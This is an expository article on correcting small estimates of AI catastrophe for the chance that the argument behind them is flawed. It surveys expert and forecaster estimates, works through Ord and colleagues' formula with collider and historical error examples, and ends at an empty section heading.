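# Model and Argument Uncertainty in Low-Probability Estimates of AI Catastrophe

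## What an estimate of AI catastrophe says and how it can be wrong

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence causing mass death or a permanent loss of human control. AI researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have published estimates ranging from about 0.1% to over 99%. Each estimate is based on some reasoning, which may be a chain of steps with a probability for each, a comparison with earlier technologies, or little more than intuition.

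Doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate of AI catastrophe can be grounds for raising or lowering it, depending on the case. Suppose a careful forecaster estimates a 0.4% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, while accepting that the work may contain a mistake. A government using the estimate must decide whether to act as though the chance were higher than 0.4%, lower, or the same. Some people feel the figure should fall because the reasoning is doubtful. But a 0.4% chance also means that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone, and doubt about the reasoning ought to weaken that confidence and push the figure up. Which response is right depends on what the number measures, how likely the argument is to fail, and what the forecaster would believe without it.

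### What the number measures

"Catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters, defines an *AI catastrophe* as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. AI systems that killed a billion people by shutting down power and food supplies would qualify. An *existential catastrophe* is worse, because humanity dies out or never recovers. An example is a collapse that leaves a few hundred thousand survivors with no prospect of rebuilding.

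The probability depends heavily on the choice of threshold. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe by the same year, the median was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. A headline figure can therefore look alarming because the threshold is low. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The threshold for a catastrophic outcome was a million deaths, roughly one eight-hundredth of the toll in the institute's definition, or $100 billion in losses.

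Many estimates also hold only under a condition. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The institute's panel supplies an example: the median expert put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% given slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% given rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Neither number is the panel's probability of catastrophe. To get that, one has to weight each figure by the probability of its scenario. For a reader who thinks rapid progress 25% likely and slow progress 75% likely, and who ignores anything in between, the sum is

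0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

Readers have to supply their own weights for the progress scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives the panel's shares for each scenario, but those are predictions of how panelists would later vote on which scenario had come about. They are not probabilities of the scenarios, so multiplying by them would give a number with no clear meaning.

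*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 0.4% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 32 million lives. At 3%, the expected loss is 240 million, so a correction of a few percentage points, which would hardly be noticeable in an election forecast, can matter a lot here.

### The output of an argument and the probability to act on

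Suppose the forecaster reached 0.4% by multiplying three probabilities: an 80% chance that AI outperforms human professionals before 2100; given that, a 5% chance that such systems permanently escape human control; and given both, a 10% chance that everyone dies as a result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has the same multi-step form. The first number is realistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert also gave 80%, although the question was whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists.

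The 0.4% is a *model output*, the probability that an argument or model gives. It is reliable only if that argument or model is sound. The *all-things-considered probability* is the one a person should act on after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong. The two are equal only by luck or when the argument is beyond doubt. *Argument failure* means a flaw in the theory, model or calculation that makes the output unreliable.

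The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction for existential risks in general. He wrote that the error-proneness of a first assessment "is itself something we must factor into our all-things-considered probability assignments", and that it often dominates where the probability is low, the stakes are high and the subject is a new technology. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes this passage and argues that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, or what the risk would be in that case. It concludes that a forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice must end up guessing, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses.

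An all-things-considered probability includes a judgment that no model supplies. But anyone who acts on the bare 0.4% is also guessing, either that the argument has no chance of failing or that the risk would be 0.4% even if it failed. It is harder to say whether any such number is good enough to justify public policy, and the answer depends partly on what the policy costs.

### Where the error can lie

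Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The roller has seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. Uncertainty about which side will land up is *randomness*, while uncertainty about what is on the three unseen sides is *ignorance*. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, the roller might say one in three, since a third of the known sides have one. But the true chance could be as low as one in six, if the unseen sides are all blank, or as high as four in six, if they all have stars. Looking at the unseen sides would reveal the true chance, but the next roll would still be unpredictable.

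Lohn considers uncertainty about AI catastrophe to be mostly ignorance, because there is no history of repeated events to draw on. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They add that outside researchers often cannot inspect the most advanced systems, and that even the developers have no blueprint of a system's internal logic, since an automated optimization process produces it from data. By contrast, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, so their low probability estimates rest on counts of actual events. A 0.4% probability of AI catastrophe instead summarizes someone's incomplete knowledge, and learning more could move it a long way in either direction.

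Touzet and colleagues split risk modeling into two parts, and ignorance can affect an estimate in either one. The first is building scenarios, which means mapping the causal steps from a source of danger to the harm. The second is estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. Mistakes in the second part come from *parameter uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model, assuming its structure is right. In the three-step example, the chance of losing control might really be 15% instead of 5%, which would raise the result from 0.4% to 1.2%.

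Mistakes in the scenarios fall under *model uncertainty*, since the model may have the wrong structure or leave out routes to catastrophe. The three-step calculation covers only AI systems that escape control, so it leaves out the possibility that a group of people uses AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. If that route had a probability of 0.5%, the total would be about 0.9%, more than double the original figure, and refining the 80%, the 5% and the 10% would not reveal the omission. The wrong structure can also make the estimate too high, for example if societies respond to early accidents by tightening control and the model has no step for that response.

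Parameter uncertainty is the easier of the two to display, since an analyst can vary each input and report a range. But the range shows only how far the answer moves while the model stays fixed, and a reader may easily mistake it for the total uncertainty.

### How far published estimates differ

In the most recent comparison, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 AI language models for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what humans have written, and nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

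Human answers to the same question vary far more. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up to about three times the median, so 5% and 16% are both accurate summaries of the same data. The question had no deadline, so the answers are hard to compare with forecasts for 2100.

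Estimates depend as much on who answers as on what the question is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who had chosen to attend a Harvard University event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, around ten times the researchers' figure. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the wording had changed and AI had progressed for more than two years between the two surveys.

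Estimates from prominent individuals are even harder to compare because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists that estimate, which was for the next decade, with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects regulation could accept Williams's number and still think extinction unlikely.

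Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected further estimates: 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei for a catastrophic outcome, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Scribner notes that some people who give such numbers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20% and described such estimates as wild guesses.

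Two older studies are still the most useful here because their organizers fixed the outcome and the date and had the participants argue with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the tournament brought together experts in fields relevant to existential risk and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the probability of many dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament defined human extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

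Estimates varied widely around the median in each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The experts may also have been inclined toward concern from the start. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where worry about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

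In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, this time recruiting people because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, and by members of the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the two groups read, debated and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. They estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. Over the course of the study, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

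The gap began at a factor of 250 and was still about 170 after eight weeks of argument. The groups represent two opposed camps, so the gap between them does not measure the spread of expert opinion at large. Part of the gap also comes from the definition of existential catastrophe. When the organizers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, a factor of about 30. A future in which AI systems held all the power, while the economy boomed and billions of people lived on, would not count as existential catastrophe in this study, although it could well count as disempowerment in the 2023 survey of researchers.

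| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Same | 5% |
| Panel experts, given slow progress | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, given rapid progress | 2026 | Same | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Same | 2.13% |
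| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Same | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Same | 3% |
| Sceptics, end of study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, end of study | 2023 | Same | 20% |

Lohn suspects that loose terminology accounts for some of the disagreement, and Lohn's own brief uses terms loosely at one point, describing the concerned group's 25% as a probability of extinction. But a large difference would remain even if everyone used the terms precisely. The sceptics and the concerned group nearly agreed that AI would exceed human performance at almost all economically relevant work by 2100, at 90% and 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, and about method. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps of logic, while the sceptics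 tended to doubt that such arguments are useful for forecasting. The disagreement about method is largely about how often arguments fail, which researchers can work on directly.

The following sections take up that work in order. Once it is clear what an estimate is conditional on, it has to be corrected for the chance that its argument is flawed. The correction averages the model output with a *fallback probability*, the one that would remain if the argument turned out to be flawed. This requires evidence on how often such arguments fail and a way to choose the fallback. The method must also handle actual forecasts below one percent, the objection that the concepts behind an estimate may be confused, and estimates built from many steps. Expected values need their own corrections, because unreliable estimates of large stakes tend to mislead, and the largest of many estimates misleads most.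 The final topics are whether the remaining uncertainty should change what anyone does, what to do if no single probability can be trusted, and whether uncertainty that deep counts for or against burdensome precautions such as delaying AI development.

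## Correcting a small probability for the chance that its argument is wrong

No argument can supply the probability that it is itself flawed, so the correction has to come from outside it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this point to risks with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. Its correction requires two numbers besides the model output, both hard to estimate.

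### The formula and the direction of the correction

Let X stand for the catastrophe happening and A for the argument being sound. A vertical bar means "given that".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(X) | The all-things-considered probability of catastrophe |
| P(X\|A) | The model output: the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound |
| P(A) | The probability that the argument is sound |
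| P(X\|not A) | The fallback probability: the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed |
| P(not A) | The probability of argument failure, equal to 1 − P(A) |

The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed. Those two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

This is a standard theorem of probability, so disputes about the method are mostly about the numbers that go into it. "Not A" means that the argument no longer supports its figure, not that the danger is real, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

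Replacing P(A) with 1 − P(not A) and rearranging gives a more useful form:

P(X) = P(X|A) + P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)].

The bracket holds the fallback probability minus the model output, so the correction raises the estimate if the fallback is higher and reduces it if the fallback is lower. If the two are equal, the estimate stays the same, however unreliable the argument. The chance of failure affects only the size of the change, not its direction. So the forecaster with the 0.4% estimate should ask what probability would seem right without the three-step calculation. If it is above 0.4%, doubt about the calculation should raise the estimate.

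### A one-in-a-billion report

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, and a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe highly unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and gives that one in a thousand as well. The formula then gives

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

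or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed, as opposed to a sound argument meeting with a one-in-a-billion event.

Since the first term cannot be negative, the total can never be less than the second:

P(X) ≥ P(X|not A) × P(not A).

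The right-hand side is the *argument-flaw floor*, the lowest probability that someone with those two beliefs can defend. A smaller model output does not lower it, and neither does a proof that the catastrophe is impossible, which makes the model output zero. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a particle collider. Replacing the one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ and keeping the other two numbers lowers the answer by about a tenth of a percent, so it is still one in a million.

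A second argument can lower the floor if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 1% chance of failing have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing. A second argument that relies on the same theory as the first helps much less, since one mistake can defeat both. Relying on several claims that must all hold raises the floor, because each claim adds another way for the argument to fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that 95% confidence in one small part of an argument that an AI system is safe required about 99.3% confidence in each of that part's seven components.

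### The same correction at three levels

This example uses three estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe: 0.1%, 20% and 95%. For illustration, it assumes that each estimate's argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the probability of catastrophe is 5% if the argument is wrong.

| Model output | Calculation | Corrected probability | Change in percentage points | Corrected figure as a multiple of the output |
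|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% | 0.59% | +0.49 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% | 18.5% | −1.5 | 0.93 |
| 95% | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% | 86% | −9 | 0.91 |

All three estimates move toward 5%, because the corrected figure is an average of the output and the fallback. Extreme estimates become more moderate as long as the fallback is moderate. The 95% estimate moves furthest in percentage points, but the 0.1% estimate changes far more in proportion, growing to almost six times its original size.

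The difference arises because the formula can lower an estimate above the fallback by at most a proportion equal to the chance of failure, here a tenth. There is no limit on the factor by which it can raise an estimate below the fallback, and that factor grows as the estimate shrinks. The forecaster's 0.4% would become 0.86%. With the 95% estimate, the chance of avoiding catastrophe shows the same effect, nearly tripling from 5% to 14%.

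The correction usually changes a small probability only slightly in absolute terms, and Ord and colleagues accept that it is not worth calculating for most risks. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire would not justify the analysis, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of a thousand lives.

### The bound for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested the method on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it began operating, some critics feared that its collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Mangano and a fellow physicist, Steven Giddings, answered with three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed:

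- Several physical theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once.
- If they did not evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they also shed their electric charge quickly. Otherwise the black holes that cosmic rays would have been making all along would already have done the damage. Known physics suggests that stable black holes could not do this.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or have long since destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

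Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability. Ord and colleagues therefore worked backwards and asked what someone would have to believe to find the risk acceptable. Let *l* be the largest acceptable number of expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, 6.5 billion × P(X) must not exceed *l*. The floor is never higher than P(X), so it has to meet the same limit:

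P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ *l* ÷ 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*.

If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 6.5 million. Suppose that only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality contains a serious error. The chance of disaster given a flawed argument could then be at most 0.15%, and anyone who thought it higher would have to oppose switching the collider on. If one argument in 1,000 contains a serious error, the maximum falls to 0.015%.

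Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a fallback below 0.15% without a substantial argument for it, and they wanted a further review by both physicists and people from outside physics. They did not estimate the risk, and their bound is not evidence that the collider was dangerous. The collider's safe operation since then does not count against them, because safe operation was almost certain even if the chance of disaster was one in 6.5 million.

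The bound is most useful for showing where the disagreement lies. A physicist who accepts the limit and the one in 10,000 has to defend a fallback below 0.15%. They could reasonably try, because one serious error in the safety report would leave much of its reasoning intact, including two of the three arguments above if the error was in the third. But Ord and colleagues are right that the low fallback is a separate claim, and "no risk of any significance" does not establish it.

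### Could the added uncertainty lower the risk instead?

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument should raise the estimate when the argument gives a very small probability. There is hardly any room below one in a billion, so practically any probability we assign in case the argument is wrong will be higher and will pull the estimate up. The same reasoning pulls extremely high estimates down. They accept the objection that, for arguments in general, a flaw can lie in either direction, so doubt makes the probability less certain without making it higher.

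Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong makes little difference when the event would be about as unlikely if the argument failed. In a fair lottery with ten million tickets, a given ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning. If someone has rigged the draw and nobody knows in whose favour, the chance is still one in ten million. The two probabilities are equal, so suspecting that the draw is rigged doesn't change the estimate, however strong the suspicion.

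Schneier's post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) shared the paper's abstract on a security blog, where readers soon raised other cases. One reader imagined a paper proving that a pink unicorn would not impale the paper's author. Even if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, the author does not face a 0.01% chance of impalement. Another reader pointed out that a theory's failure raises the probability only if the reasonable alternatives predict a higher one, which nobody can know without examining them. The formula handles both cases correctly, but the claim that "practically any fallback will be higher" does not.

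The philosopher David Thorstad has a more general reason to expect very small fallback probabilities. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) argues that competing claims about the far future cannot all be true, so most must have very low probabilities, and a strong claim needs evidence before it deserves a higher one. For example, he says nobody should give a 1% chance to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he might put the chance below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in a comment on the essay that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that neither side can treat its own starting point as the default.

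Thorstad's point is strong against a detailed scenario, such as a particular sequence of events by which a particular AI system kills everyone, but weaker against the broad claim that AI causes a catastrophe, which covers many scenarios. Chappell is right that the fallback probability for such a broad claim is open to dispute.

Another weakness of this correction is that flawed arguments often reach true conclusions. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects examples from mathematics. Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true while perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers and repaired all but one without major changes to the theorems. Gwern contrasts mathematics with psychology and sociology, where bad methods usually produce bad results. Reasoning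 about AI catastrophe is probably closer to psychology in this respect than to mathematics.

The chance of failure and the fallback probability have to refer to the same kind of flaw. Suppose 10% of arguments contain a flaw, but nine in ten of those flaws leave the conclusion unchanged. Then only 1% of arguments fail in a way that calls for the 5% fallback, and the correction raises an output of 0.1% to about 0.15%. Combining the 10% with the 5% would instead give 0.59%, which is about four times too high.

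Gwern also argues that errors in estimates of existential risk usually make the risk look too large. If an asteroid predicted to kill everyone is deadlier than calculated, the outcome is the same, but if it is less deadly, half of humanity may survive. This is true of calculations of how deadly a disaster would be, because extinction is the worst possible result. But a tiny probability is already close to zero, so correcting an error could raise it far more than lower it.

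### Would the method forbid dropping a pencil?

Because no argument is certain and the destruction of the world is an enormous loss, the floor might seem to rule out even the most trivial act. Rob Adams, another of Schneier's readers, made this point with an invented theory of "pencilets", in which a pencil that hits the ground fast enough turns all matter into pencil. Adams gave a one in 10,000 chance that physicists' objections are wrong and, if they are, a one in ten chance that pencilets are real. The product is one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths with 6 billion people alive, although Adams put the number in the millions. Either figure is far above the limit of 1,000 in the collider example.

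Ord and colleagues had anticipated the pencil example. Nobody knows of a plausible way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The expected losses then cancel out, because a decision depends on the difference between the probability of catastrophe with the act and without it. They add that their method applies only a weak form of decision theory, so it could go wrong only if decision theory itself were flawed. That claim is too strong, because bad inputs can also make the method go wrong. Adams's figure of one in ten is a bad input, because refuting the physicists would not make this particular theory nearly that likely.

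The cancelling works only if there is no more reason to fear acting than not acting. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, offers two tests for arguments that rest on a mere possibility. The first asks whether the act could just as plausibly have an opposite effect of equal importance. The second asks whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the act. The worry about the pencil can be dismissed because the bad outcome is just as plausible without the act. Hansson contrasts such cases with that of a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, points it at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. There is no reason to think the pistol is loaded, yet a warning that it might be is worth heeding, because pulling the trigger could put a bullet in his head and putting the pistol down carries no comparable danger.

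Many real decisions fall between the pencil and pistol cases. One of Schneier's readers suggested that *not* running the collider might cause extinction by delaying a discovery that humanity will one day need to survive. This possibility does not automatically cancel the black-hole worry, because the two scenarios involve different mechanisms and there is no reason to expect them to be equally likely. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves similarly defends indifference between unknown consequences in simple cases but finds it problematic in complex ones. Thorstad also warns against answering one far-fetched scenario with another, since both sides can keep naming them forever. Weighing such scenarios requires an argument about which is more plausible, and the pencil reply does not provide one.

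AI policy is a complex case of this kind. Restricting AI might prevent a loss of control, but it might also deprive humanity of help against a pandemic, and these effects don't cancel out by default. However, the worry that the method gives weight to absurdly small probabilities hardly applies to AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection that heeding tiny probabilities would prohibit almost anything by noting that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. Those claims could be wrong, but even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study ended with a median of 0.12%, about 8,000 times the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the collider example.

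### Doubting the correction itself

*Probing the Improbable* is also an argument, so it too may be flawed. Ord and colleagues agree and apply their method to their own work. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% goes to their corrected figure of one in a million:

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001.

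The result is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. They conclude that even serious doubt about the method should not move an estimate more than a factor of ten from their answer.

That depends on how serious the doubt is. A reader who gave the method only a one in a thousand chance of being right would end up at two in a billion, close to the report's original estimate. Doubting a theorem of probability that much would be odd, but the inputs are open to more doubt, and the 90% calculation does not examine them separately. Suppose the reader considers fallbacks of one in a thousand and one in a billion equally likely. The average is about one in two thousand, which gives a corrected probability of about one in two million. Almost all of that average comes from the higher value, so the correction remains large despite considerable doubt about the fallback,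 provided the higher value deserves substantial weight, which Thorstad would deny for many claims.

The judgment that an argument has a 10% chance of failing may itself be mistaken, and so may any judgment about that judgment. One objection, which *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2011) traces to David Hume, is that this series never ends and so leaves the original probability undetermined.

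An endless series of doubts about an argument can still converge to a definite probability that it is sound. Suppose an argument is 90% likely to be sound if the judgment about it is right, and 60% likely if that judgment is wrong. Suppose the same two figures apply to the judgment itself, to the judgment about that judgment, and so on. The probability that the argument is sound falls from 90% to 87% with one layer of doubt, 86.1% with two, and 85.7% with infinitely many. The chance that the argument fails therefore rises from 10% to a limit of 14.3%. If the argument's estimate is 0.1% and the fallback estimate, used if the argument fails, is 5%, the corrected probability rises from 0.59% to 0.80%.

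The corrected probability depends heavily on the value assumed for the case where a judgment is wrong. If that value is 10% instead of 60%, the series converges to a 50% chance that the argument is sound, and the corrected probability is 2.55%.

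## Estimating how often such arguments fail

The examples so far have mostly assumed that an argument about AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of failing. Nobody can measure that chance for a single argument, but a forecaster can estimate it by examining the argument's parts separately and by comparing the argument with similar work that others have since checked.

### Theory, model and calculation

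Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. The *theory* is the general background knowledge, including a field's accepted ways of doing research. The *model* applies the theory to the case at hand, and the *calculation* produces a number from the model. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an astronomer might use Newtonian mechanics as the theory. The model would contain the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and the choice of which planets to include. The calculation would give the asteroid's path.

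A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly true. It has to be *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for most asteroids but not for the electrons in an atom. Let T mean that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct. The probability that the argument is sound is then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

and the probability of argument failure, P(not A), is one minus the result.

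Suppose the forecaster with the 0.4% estimate is 90% confident in the theory, which here is a set of general ideas about how AI systems acquire goals. The forecaster is 80% confident in the three-step model if the theory is adequate, and 99% confident in the arithmetic. The product is about 71%, which leaves about a 29% chance that the argument fails. With the 5% fallback used earlier, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 1.7%. Almost all of the doubt comes from the theory and the model, because the arithmetic only multiplies three numbers and is easy to check.

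The formula uses P(M|T) instead of P(M) because a model built on an inadequate theory is usually inadequate too. In the example, if the model can be adequate only when the theory is, P(M) is 90% × 80% = 72%. Multiplying 72% by 90% again would count the theory's possible failure twice and make the argument look less reliable than it is.

Ord and colleagues treat the accuracy of the calculation as independent of the theory and the model, since a calculation can be correct even when the model is wrong. This assumption is reasonable for simple slips but less so for a long project. A rushed team is more likely to make mistakes in both the model and the calculation, and a researcher who expects a certain answer may not recheck a calculation that produces it.

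### How respected arguments have failed

A trivial calculation error can do great damage. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric units.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of theory failure. Kelvin calculated from the planet's temperature and heat conduction that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. The estimate left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Ord and colleagues point out that the same omission today would be a model failure, because physicists now know about radioactivity.

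The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, were leading physicists who understood the relevant theory and knew that the stakes were high. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had left the reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, out of their model. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

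The last case is a safety argument like the one for the Large Hadron Collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States, some people worried that it might produce *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space, yet the Moon and stars are still there. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the model. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see a record of survival even if such disasters were common.

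An influential early analysis put the risk from strange matter at RHIC below two in a billion. Its argument was flawed, but its conclusion survived: Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Someone who counts RHIC as an argument failure should therefore not combine it with a fallback estimate meant for cases where the conclusion fails too.

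Ord and colleagues picked these cases because something went wrong in them, so they show how arguments fail and reveal nothing about how often.

### Error rates in published science

One way to estimate how often arguments fail is to count retractions. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 of the articles in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a statistical model, that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if all articles got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flaws go unnoticed or never lead to a retraction. But critics have called the model too simple, and some retractions are for misconduct rather than honest error. Unintentional errors accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002.

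Ord and colleagues also report that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. The figure comes from *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, in which García-Berthou and Alcaraz recalculated published P values. A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work. Most of the errors were harmless, since only one of the 27 incorrect P values turned a statistically significant result into a non-significant one. Errors of that kind therefore affected about 0.4% of the results. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, adds that three of the 21 faulty values from *Nature* came from a single table that listed P as 0.001 where the intended value was presumably "less than 0.001".

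*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* reports a much larger check, covering 16,695 articles. It found that 9.7% of P values did not match the other reported numbers, and 1.4% were wrong by enough to change whether the result counted as significant. Because a typical article reports many P values, 12.9% of articles contained at least one of these serious errors. The rate per article is the better guide to an argument that depends on every step.

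None of these checks can detect a wrong method applied with correct arithmetic. Jeng found such an error in García-Berthou and Alcaraz's own paper. One of its two main findings, about the final digits of published statistics, came from a test designed for continuous quantities, but digits are discrete. The finding disappeared when Jeng used a suitable test, although the 11% figure was unaffected.

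Ord and colleagues separately consider an error rate of one in 1,000 reasonable for simple calculations. Studies suggest that hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better.

Small error rates add up in a long argument. The strange-matter analysis for RHIC needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

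1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%,

which is more than a million times the analysis's own bound on the yearly risk. At one error per 1,000 steps, the total would be about 3%. Nobody measured the rate of 1 in 10,000, so the 0.3% is an illustration of how errors accumulate. It also assumes that an error in any step would ruin the argument, whereas some errors are too small to matter.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

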